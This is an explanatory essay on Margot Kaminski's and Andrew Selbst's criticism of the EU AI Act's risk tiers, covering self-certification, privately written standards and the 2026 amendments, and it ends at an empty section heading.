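# Margot Kaminski on the EU AI Act's risk tiers

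## Kaminski's writings and how the AI Act is built

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that the European Union's AI Act treats AI as a risky product that companies should fix and then sell. In her view, this approach suits physical safety better than fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Violations of rights are hard to measure, and EU law does not usually treat any level of them as tolerable.

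The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation rather than a directive, it binds companies and governments in all 27 member states without each state having to pass its own law. Kaminski's criticism starts from the tension between two aims in Article 1, which are to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in the EU's single market and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

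### Kaminski and her work

Kaminski came to AI law through her research on drones. In 2018, while the EU was overhauling its data protection rules, she held a Fulbright-Schuman grant to study how EU privacy law dealt with drones. The research raised questions about autonomous systems and AI that occupied her for the next five or six years, the University of Colorado (2025) reported when it named her Moses Lasky Professor of Law. According to the University of Colorado Law School's page *Margot Kaminski*, she directs the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the school's technology policy centre, and is co-writing a casebook on AI law. In 2024 she was a Fernand Braudel Senior Fellow at the European University Institute in Florence, where she worked on comparative AI law.

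Kaminski set out the theory behind her view of the Act in 2023, in the Boston University Law Review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*. The article describes how American and European lawmakers were converging on risk regulation, by which she means law that tries to reduce possible harms across a whole system, usually before they happen, rather than remedy individual injuries afterwards. It compares bills in the US Congress and the states, a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the draft AI Act. It also introduces "policy baggage", her term for the known tools and problems that lawmakers take on when they borrow risk regulation from other fields. Lawfare published a shorter version, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the same year. Its summary urges regulators to do better than "light-touch risk regulation".

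Both 2023 texts predate the final law. Kaminski was writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose AI models, no right to an explanation of an AI decision, and no requirement that organisations using AI assess its effect on fundamental rights. Legislators later added all three, so some of what she wrote about the draft does not apply to the Act as passed.

The main source on the Act's final text is *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal published it in volume 40 and posted it in March 2026. Much of the article explains EU institutions and the Act's provisions to American lawyers. The rest is criticism. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning a law with hard enforcement outside and soft, delegated content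 inside. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, a few months after the article came out, and some details have since changed.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Kaminski wrote with Rebecca Crootof and Nicholson Price, deals in part with the draft AI Act's rules on human oversight. Her chapter with Gianclaudio Malgieri covers the Act's right to explanation.

### Providers, deployers and the product-safety model

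Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally, so someone who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer. The 2021 draft called deployers "users", as does writing from that period.

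A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider, and it must do nearly all the work of showing that the system meets the law. The employer that buys the software is the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, usually keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it used a high-risk system in making decisions about them. If the employer substantially modifies the software, it becomes a provider and takes on the heavier duties.

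The provider's duties follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety law, which also governs toys, lifts and medical devices. In outline, it works in four steps.

1. **Essential requirements.** The law states in general terms what a product must achieve. For high-risk AI, providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.
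2. **Conformity assessment.** Before sale, someone checks the product against those requirements. For AI the check covers the provider's quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the system once it is in use. Depending on the type of system, the provider does this itself or brings in an outside body.
3. **CE mark.** The provider puts the letters "CE" on the product and may then sell it anywhere in the EU.
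4. **Surveillance after sale.** National market surveillance authorities police what is on the market. Providers must keep their documentation for ten years and report serious risks. An authority can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching many of the duties on providers and deployers. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7 percent for using AI in a way the Act bans.

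### What the tiers contain

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers by listing them. A system's tier depends mainly on what its provider intends it to be used for. Kaminski and Selbst compare this system of tiers to a traffic light.

Red covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. These include social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or in education (except for medical or safety reasons), and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Police also may not use real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with three exceptions, such as searching for specific victims or responding to an imminent threat to life. These excepted uses need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Kaminski and Selbst think the list mostly reflects news stories of the time, and they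 call the scraping rule the "Clearview AI ban" after the American facial recognition company. The bans are in the body of the Act, so changing them requires the full legislative process.

Yellow is the high-risk tier, where most of the Act's text lies, and a system can enter it in two ways. One is through existing product law: AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if that product already needs an outside safety check. Medical devices and lifts are typical cases. The other way is through Annex III, a list of eight areas:

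- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The Commission can add uses within these eight areas without going through the full legislative process.

Article 6(3) also lets providers exempt some systems in the areas listed in Annex III. A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs "a narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Nobody checks that decision beforehand, but the provider must document it and register the system in an EU database. Providers cannot exempt systems that profile people.

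Green covers everything else, such as spam filters and computer opponents in video games. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for these systems and imposes few requirements, though their providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall outside the risk tiers. The tiers sort systems by intended purpose, which is difficult for a model with no single purpose, and ChatGPT appeared when the draft was already well advanced. Legislators therefore added a separate part, which requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including model evaluation and incident reporting. The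 Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which do not undergo conformity assessment. If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the rules for high-risk systems also apply to that system.

### Three tiers or four

Most accounts of the Act describe four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), but Kaminski and Selbst count three. They differ over Article 50, whose transparency duties the four-tier accounts treat as the "limited-risk" tier. Under Article 50, people must be able to recognise a chatbot as an AI system, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when an emotion recognition system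 is analysing them.

Kaminski and Selbst place these duties among the Act's "ad hoc" elements, outside the product-safety core. Their count seems to describe the structure better, because Article 50 does not mark off a separate class of systems. If a shop uses AI to read its customers' emotions, for example, the system is high-risk under Annex III, and Article 50 also requires the shop to inform the customers. On the four-tier picture, that system would be in two tiers at once. The traffic light has a similar weakness, since one system can fall into several of its categories, as the legal scholar Nicolas Petit pointed out to Kaminski and Selbst. The four-tier count is still useful in practice because it shows a company with an ordinary customer-service chatbot that it has a legal duty, which the label "green light" would lead it to overlook.

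### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) was to take effect in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amended timetable is as follows.

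| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; the duty on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; most other remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
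| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The prohibitions therefore now apply, as do the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk requirements, which are the main target of Kaminski's criticism, do not yet apply. The Omnibus attributes this delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards that would tell providers how to comply and to delays in setting up the national authorities.

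Some systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules after the start dates in the table. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

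The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Deployers break the law if they use a system to produce such material. Providers break it if they design a system to do so, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable safety measures against it. The bans therefore include a product-safety test, since a general image generator can stay on sale if its provider fits adequate safeguards.

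When Kaminski and Selbst wrote, the proposal was to stop requiring providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption to register their systems. The European Union kept the requirement in the final law, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and cut only two items from the information providers must enter.

The changes also move machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The AI Office takes over supervision from national authorities for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must now go through the market surveillance authority to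 get documents under the Act, but they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

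## Treating AI as a risk and sorting it into tiers

The case for regulating AI as a risk begins with how hard it is to sue over the harm AI causes. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, she may never learn that software made the choice. If she finds out, she needs experts to explain why it scored her low, and the company can argue that its programmers could not have foreseen the result. Kaminski collects these arguments in her Boston University article, along with the point that many AI harms are small for each person but large in total, so few people have reason to go to court. Regulators who act before a system goes on sale can demand tests and a safer design without settling who was to blame for a particular injury.

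Kaminski illustrates the difference with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video. But the crash also had earlier causes. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, kept the long shifts, and overridden the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo's tests showed that its braking system would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20. Punishing the driver corrected none of these earlier causes. Kaminski thinks the language of risk describes such cases better in many ways, though she notes that people who use it also take for granted that self-driving cars will come and will kill some people.

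Under Recital 26 of the Act, the rules should also be proportionate to "the intensity and scope of the risks". A company that makes spam filters therefore does not have to complete the paperwork required of a company that makes credit-scoring software, and authorities can assign their limited staff to areas where mistakes do the most damage.

One can accept all of this and still find that the Act does not carry it out. Legislators negotiated the list of high-risk uses with little data on how often each use causes harm. A harmless tool can be classed as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. The Act also gives little weight to benefits. The Commission must consider them when it adds a use to the list, but the Act's risk management provisions deal with harms. EU rules on medical devices, by contrast, let a manufacturer weigh a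 device's benefits against its risks. The Commission could fix some of these problems by issuing guidelines and amending the list.

Kaminski objects to risk regulation as an approach, and she includes her own earlier work in the criticism. She had called for impact assessments and other regulation in advance, and she now writes that such arguments generally overlooked the consequences of choosing risk regulation. She still does not want lawmakers to abandon it, because other kinds of law fit AI harms poorly too. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) says that well-designed risk regulation should also contain precautionary rules and liability.

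### Policy baggage

The policy baggage that Kaminski describes includes the assumption that a technology is worth using once someone has fixed it, which the American law professor Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". Kaminski gives the example of an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care, which estimated medical need from past spending. Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have picked. The researchers who found this in 2019 proposed a better measure of need and did not ask hospitals to stop using the algorithm.

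In that case a repair was arguably the right answer, since the programme gave sick people more care. Amazon instead decided not to use a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The AI Act leaves the choice between repairing a system and not using it largely to companies. Legislators considered whether a use should be allowed at all only for the practices they banned. A provider of high-risk software, such as a program that ranks job applicants, must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but nobody has to ask whether employers should use such a program at all.

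Risk regulation also tends to overlook harms that can't be measured. Kaminski argues that a government agency required to measure and reduce the harms of a facial recognition system will probably work on its error rate and neglect the effect of constant surveillance, which the agency can't measure. Reducing errors may even make that effect worse, because a more accurate system is better at tracking people.

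Policy choices can also pass as technical ones. Wendy Wagner, who studies the regulation of toxic substances, calls this the "science charade". For example, American regulators used a factor of one hundred to turn the results of animal studies into safe limits for people. The number looked scientific, but it reflected a judgement about how cautious to be. Choosing a mathematical test of fairness for AI also means choosing between legal views. Some lawyers take non-discrimination to mean treating everyone alike, and others think it requires correcting for existing disadvantage. The 2021 draft required providers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds", and Article 9 of the final Act keeps that requirement. Kaminski asks how anyone could apply it to privacy, dignity or autonomy. Private standards bodies will provide much of the answer.

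Regulators may also treat unknown risks as if they were zero. Kaminski gives the example of American regulators who assumed that buried nuclear waste would stay where it was, despite knowing they had no proof. The rock turned out to have cracks that let water through, and plutonium can travel in water. She expects similar surprises from AI, because complex systems fail in ways that nobody can list beforehand. Risk regulation by itself usually doesn't compensate anyone who is harmed. Kaminski wants liability alongside it, partly because courts can respond to a surprise after it happens.

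### What an average conceals

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which Kaminski and Selbst call a quantified definition that suits human rights badly. That reading seems a little too strict. The word "combination" does not require anyone to multiply numbers, and Kaminski acknowledges in her 2023 article that some risk assessment is qualitative. A provider could rate a threat to privacy as "severe" without putting a figure on it. The problem is harder to avoid at the testing stage, where the Act requires metrics and thresholds.

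Figures for a whole population can also hide what happens to part of it. In an invented example, a benefits office uses software to look for fraud among 100,000 claimants, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The error rate is 0.5 percent for nine-tenths of the claimants, which makes 450 mistakes, and 5.5 percent for the remaining tenth, which makes 550. If the office tolerates an overall rate of 2 percent, the software passes, even though people in the smaller group are 11 times as likely to be wrongly flagged and account for more than half of the mistakes.

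The Act partly addresses this. Providers must use data with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and their instructions to deployers must cover how well it performs for specific groups. These duties would expose the gap in the example if the smaller group were, say, women over 60. They would help less if its members shared a trait that nobody thought to test, such as an irregular work history. The Act also sets no limit on how large a gap can be.

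### Four models of risk regulation

Part of the disagreement over AI law comes from people using the same words for different things. Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, each with its own history.

| Model | Where it comes from | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US federal agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Officials measure a harm and usually weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits |
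| Democratic oversight | The US National Environmental Policy Act | An assessment goes to the public before a project starts, so that people can debate it |
| Allocation of resources by risk | The UK's Hampton Report of 2005 | A regulator scores firms or activities and concentrates inspections on the riskiest |
| Enterprise risk management | Company practice; guidance from NIST | A company keeps looking for its own risks and reducing them |

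The models can work against each other. A company that must publish what it finds may search less thoroughly for problems, so public oversight can weaken internal risk management. Public consultation is also slow and expensive, so it is hard to repeat each time a system changes. According to Kaminski, many disputes arise because lawmakers adopt one model while critics want another. Campaigners who call for algorithmic impact assessments often have the American environmental law in mind, but they get a document that stays inside the company. The final AI Act is somewhat more open, since it creates a public database of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, though the detailed documentation is for the authorities.

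Kaminski calls the draft Act a clear descendant of the British model, combined with product safety law. The resemblance is loose, though. Under the Hampton approach, a regulator starts from the risks it wants to manage and can change its scores as it learns more about a firm. Under the AI Act, legislators did the main sorting in advance, so a careful provider of exam-marking software is in the same tier as a careless one. The tier determines a company's legal duties as well as how closely it is inspected.

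### The bans

The Act's prohibitions depart furthest from the habit of fixing a technology so that people can use it. Kaminski and Selbst consider bans a remarkable legal tool but find the choice of what to ban unconvincing. They call the rule against social scoring the "let's-not-be-China ban", and the one against predicting that a person will commit a crime the "Minority Report ban", after the film in which police arrest people for future murders. Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman, whom they cite, also criticised the list of bans as arbitrary in a 2023 article on the weak factual basis of the Act's risk categories.

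News stories are a reasonable place to look for harm, because lawmakers can learn from a scandal about something no company would have reported. But a practice that has not made the news stays off the list, even if it does as much damage.

Kaminski and Selbst also see two advantages in bans. The first is that a ban makes clear what companies may not do, whereas a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy leaves them unsure what is required. The second is that public lawmakers made the choice and left little for anyone else to decide. Both advantages depend on how legislators write the ban. The ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety purposes, which companies can interpret broadly. The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes, which use a test of reasonable safeguards, are even less clear.

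### Cliff effects

Sharp tiers produce what Kaminski calls cliff effects, where a small change in the facts brings a large change in legal treatment. Biometric identification is the main example. With a few exceptions, the Act bans police from using it to identify people live in public. If officers film a demonstration and run the recording through the same software the next day, the Act treats the software as a high-risk system and permits its use, even though the demonstrators lose their anonymity either way.

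Kaminski and Selbst expect companies to try hard to stay within what is permitted. They also cite Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who warned about the 2021 draft that once a police force installs cameras and software for a permitted use, it has the equipment for other uses. Francesca Palmiotto, another legal scholar they quote, objects that criminal suspects, migrants and asylum seekers end up with less protection.

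The final Act regulates after-the-fact identification more strictly than the draft did. Under Article 26, police who use it to search for a suspect must get approval from a court or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, and they may not use it in an untargeted way. But this is one of the high-risk rules that legislators have postponed to December 2027. Until then, the limits on police searches of old footage come from data protection law and national law.

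A provider can also claim an exemption from the high-risk tier if its system only does preparatory work for a human decision, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. Kaminski and Selbst point out that this person's role may be genuine or "performative". If an employee approves every recommendation in two seconds, the review changes little for the applicant, but on paper the software has only done preparatory work. The exemption does not cover a system that materially influences the decision, though an authority would have to discover that influence afterwards.

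Kaminski objects to tiers that are too distinct, but also to laws that apply the same requirements to every system. Both objections are hard to meet at once, because any line between tiers will separate some similar cases. Assessing each system on its facts would avoid this problem, but companies would not know their duties until someone had done the assessment, and the bans are attractive because they offer certainty. The stronger complaint is that the Act draws a line based on the delay between filming a crowd and identifying the people in it, which has little to do with how badly the identification affects them.

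### Models without a single purpose

The tiers are based on the assumption that one company develops a system for a particular purpose and another uses it for that purpose. Kaminski and Selbst argue that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI. The same chatbot can write a poem and rank job applicants.

The Act deals with some of this by taking later uses into account. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Kaminski and Selbst mention fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for its own needs. The rule seems reasonable when the company has changed the model and can test the result. It works less well for a small employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, because the employer could become a provider and have to answer for training data it knows nothing about.

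The Act uses a different idea of risk for the models themselves. A model can count as a "systemic risk" because of the computing used to train it, or because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Neither test measures the probability or severity of a harm. The computing threshold also means that models just above and just below it are treated very differently. President Biden's executive order on AI set a similar threshold ten times higher. Kaminski and Selbst cite the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2025 had counted about 20 models above the European threshold and one above the American threshold.

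The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it based on other factors, such as the number of users. A rough proxy may be the best available starting point, because nobody can calculate the odds of harm for a product with thousands of possible uses. But using one means that the part of the Act covering the best-known AI products does not sort them by danger in the way recital 26 describes.

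### Uptake or precaution

Kaminski and Selbst think it is a mistake to read the AI Act as following the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious harm before the science is certain. American lawyers often assume that European technology laws follow this principle. But Article 1 gives equal weight to the uptake of AI and protection from it, and recital 1 stops member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless the Act authorises them. They suggest that the EU may have wanted to attract AI business by legislating first, with protecting citizens as a secondary goal.

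Critics who call the Act precautionary also have evidence. The Commission admitted while preparing the proposal that solid data on harm from AI were scarce, but it went ahead. The Act bans some practices. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it, and a provider that thinks its product is harmless must justify the exemption.

How far this amounts to precaution depends on the definition. As Kaminski notes, the EU's General Court held in 2002 that the precautionary principle requires authorities to put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. An act that gives the two equal weight doesn't meet that standard. American law offers stricter examples. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective, and nuclear reactors also need a public authority's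 certification first. Most AI systems in the EU need no permission, and for many high-risk ones, providers do their own checks.

The bans are precautionary and the checks before sale are mildly so, but the Act as a whole starts from the position that companies may use AI. The postponement of the high-risk rules is consistent with this, since the systems can stay on sale until the requirements apply. The critics may still be right that compliance costs too much, because a law can be expensive to follow without being cautious about what it allows. The evidence is weaker for the claim that protecting citizens was a secondary aim. The Act's text supports treating it as an equal aim, and the private priorities of the EU's institutions can only be inferred.

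### Rights instead of risks

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, who worked on AI policy at the digital rights organisation Access Now, go further than Kaminski. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), written with Alessia Zornetta and quoted by Kaminski and Selbst, they say that the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 has mainly aimed to increase uptake, with harm as a secondary concern. Leufer and Hidvegi have argued for a law based on rights, which would start from protections that everyone has, whatever tier a system is in. A company would have to show that its system respects those protections before using it. People would be protected even if a system was unlikely to violate their rights.

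Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, argues in *Beyond Data* (2022) that regulators can and should use risk assessment to protect human rights. He adapts existing human rights impact assessments from international practice. Under his method, assessors consider each right separately and rate how likely and how serious an interference would be, from low to very high. They therefore do not need to put a number on dignity, and cannot offset a loss of privacy with a gain in safety.

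This is a good answer to the complaint that rights are impossible to measure. Kaminski herself says human rights impact assessments are in some ways a good model for AI, because they deal with contested harms that are hard to quantify. But she worries that lawmakers who concentrate on assessments forget other tools, such as licensing.

Mantelero's method is less helpful for deciding how much harm the law should accept. Kaminski and Selbst say that the question in EU law is typically whether someone has violated a right, while under a risk framework some harm to rights is expected to remain. The contrast is less sharp than that, because the EU Charter allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate, so judges already consider how serious an interference is. But a judge who finds a limit proportionate has found no violation, whereas a provider that accepts a 1 percent rate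 of discriminatory decisions has accepted violations, which are unlawful even if the provider rates them "low".

Legislators moved some way toward Mantelero's position when they added Article 27 to the final Act. It requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people face and what the organisation will do if it happens. Article 27 does not set a level of expected harm at which the organisation must abandon the system.

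## Self-certification and privately written standards

Kaminski and Selbst object that the AI Act groups software for judging people with lifts and toys, although such software often works as part of a bureaucracy. A company that sells lifts has to make sure they are safe, but a benefits office that refuses a claim must usually, by law, give reasons and let the claimant challenge them.

This affects who is responsible for the result. Under the Act, the provider decides how much human supervision a system needs, and the deployer follows the provider's instructions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price concluded that under the draft Act, nobody was really responsible for the human and the machine together. The final Act narrows this gap by requiring deployers to assign competent staff and monitor the system. But the provider's manual still largely determines how much weight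 a recruiter should give a score.

Kaminski and Selbst also argue that a law relying on product recalls accepts some harm before anyone acts. The reliance on recalls is fairly weak evidence for this, since data protection authorities also tend to act after a violation. The duty to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level supports their point better.

The product model has a practical justification. Hundreds of employers may buy the same recruitment software, and none of them can inspect its training data, but the company that built it can correct a fault once for all of them. The legal scholar Marco Almada told Kaminski and Selbst that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses the same model but avoids many of the AI Act's difficulties because its subject is much more technical. Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the AI Act's problem in the title of their 2025 article, *Between the Rock of Product Safety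 and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights*.

### A CV-screening tool under the Act

A program that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, unless the company selling it can use the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, do preparatory work, improve something a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.

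The scoring program can't use any of these grounds, because it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. Scoring job applicants fits this definition, even if a recruiter also reads every CV. A program that only copies dates and qualifications into a standard form doesn't evaluate anyone, so its provider could claim the exemption. Kaminski and Selbst call Article 6(3) a "significant potential loophole". In recruitment, the profiling rule seems to close most of it.

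The company must therefore meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Each leaves it with a question that the Act does not answer.

| Article | What the company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify foreseeable risks, including from likely misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level | How many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, suited to the setting | Whether CVs from German engineers will do for hiring nurses in Portugal |
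| 11 and 12 | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | How much detail is enough |
| 13 | Tell employers how accurate the program is, where it fails and how it performs for specific groups | Which groups to test |
| 14 | Design the program so that people can oversee it | How closely a recruiter should check each score |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whether to measure accuracy against past hiring decisions or later performance at work |

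The same question about data came up in 2016, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that nobody had yet completed a study checking COMPAS, a risk score used in sentencing, against the state's own population.

Next, the company assesses itself under Annex VI. Its staff check the technical documentation, the monitoring plan and the quality management system, which must include the thirteen elements listed in Article 17, from a compliance strategy to procedures for reporting serious incidents. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and starts selling. No outsider has to review the program first, but a market surveillance authority can do so later and can demand full access to the documentation and the training data.

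Harmonised standards make this self-assessment much easier. If the company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the program is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that its method is good enough. An authority can still set the presumption aside if it finds shortcomings in the standard.

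### Three assessment routes

Whether an outside body checks a high-risk system before sale depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, including hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | Whoever that law requires, normally an outside body |

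The Act requires an outside check for AI that controls a lift door but not for software that can shut someone out of hundreds of jobs. Critics such as Leufer and Hidvegi say this shows the Act does not take fundamental rights seriously enough. The EU's data protection regulators asked for outside assessment in 2021, but legislators turned them down.

Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the Act puts health and safety ahead of rights. Critical infrastructure doesn't fit that explanation, because providers of AI for power grids also assess themselves, even though a grid failure can kill people. Kaminski and Selbst find this even more surprising than the treatment of rights. A simpler explanation is that legislators kept outside checks where EU law already had assessors and created few new ones.

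An outside check might also achieve less than critics hope. In October 2021, Kaminski reviewed *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. In that paper, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the outside bodies are usually private certification firms, unlike the public authorities that license medicines. A private firm hired to check the CV program would face the same open questions as the company's own staff, and its check could be more useful once standards had answered them. But for biometric systems, the arrival of standards allows providers to skip the outside check.

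### Hard law around soft duties

The "legal exoskeleton" that Kaminski and Selbst describe is hard on the outside because authorities can fine companies or take their products off the market. The company selling the CV program can be fined for breaching its main duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of annual revenue for giving an authority misleading information. The maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent applies only to breaches of the bans. Because the bans are also among the Act's clearest rules, the metaphor fits the high-risk duties best.

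Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, are to write standards that make those duties specific. Kaminski and Selbst expect these standards to become the law in practice, because companies want certainty. The standards might set figures, such as a maximum error rate, or repeat the Act's vague language. A vague standard could tell a company to "define suitable accuracy metrics". The company would know no more than before, but following the standard would give it a legal presumption in its favour.

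Deciding how many qualified applicants a program may wrongly reject is a political choice, and Kaminski had already warned that risk regulation can make such choices look technical. Voters can remove politicians who make these choices, but not the members of a standards committee. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the Act places a "constitutional bomb" under a framework that had worked well for ordinary products. Kaminski and Selbst call it "downright bizarre" to delegate decisions about fundamental rights to private standards bodies.

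Defenders can point out that European standards bodies are less private than American ones. They work at the Commission's request and under EU law, and the Act calls for balanced representation of everyone with an interest. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice considered a request by two non-profit organisations to the Commission for copies of toy safety standards, which the standards bodies sell. The Court held that the standards formed part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The ruling gives a job applicant a strong claim to read the standard behind the software that rejected her, though she still has no vote on its contents.

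The European Commission provides another check by reviewing the substance of each finished standard before deciding whether to list it, according to its *General FAQ*. Under Article 41, it can also write its own "common specifications", including when standards deal poorly with fundamental rights. These powers are the best reply to the objection about legitimacy, because they give a public body the final decision.

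Its value depends on how strict the Commission is, and Kaminski and Selbst have doubts. They note that in 2015 and 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Commission-approved arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because the arrangements violated fundamental rights. The process also remains hard to follow from outside. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission in November 2026 to improve transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

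### American and Chinese influence

World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Kaminski and Selbst argue that this gives other countries a way to shape European AI law. China has become more active in international standards bodies. The American agency NIST published its AI risk framework in 2023, well before Europe had any standard under the Act. In July 2025 the White House said it would use international standards bodies to promote American values. Kaminski and Selbst think the EU is as likely to import American and Chinese values through standards as to export its own.

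The Commission seems to share some of this worry. It left the telecommunications standards body ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it feared American and Chinese influence there. The trade rules also allow an exception where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and the Act requires standards to be consistent with EU values and fundamental rights.

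The first finished standard is modest evidence against the prediction. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate one for the AI Act. Their standard covers quality management, however, where foreign influence would matter less than in the standards on data and risk.

### Product regulators and fundamental rights

The bodies that enforce the high-risk rules also come from product safety. In Jotwell, Kaminski recounts Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's warning that officials used to inspecting goods would have to judge manipulative online practices and the use of algorithms in welfare systems. Finland planned to share the work among ten existing authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency.

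Member states can choose differently, though. Kaminski and Selbst report that Luxembourg and Malta picked their data protection authorities, while Poland and Romania planned new bodies. For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, Article 74 requires a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The objection is therefore weakest where the state has the most power over people, and stronger for private uses such as hiring. The company with the CV program might deal with a privacy regulator in one country and a cybersecurity agency in another, and the two may well disagree about which risks to rights are acceptable.

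### The complaint that the duties are too heavy

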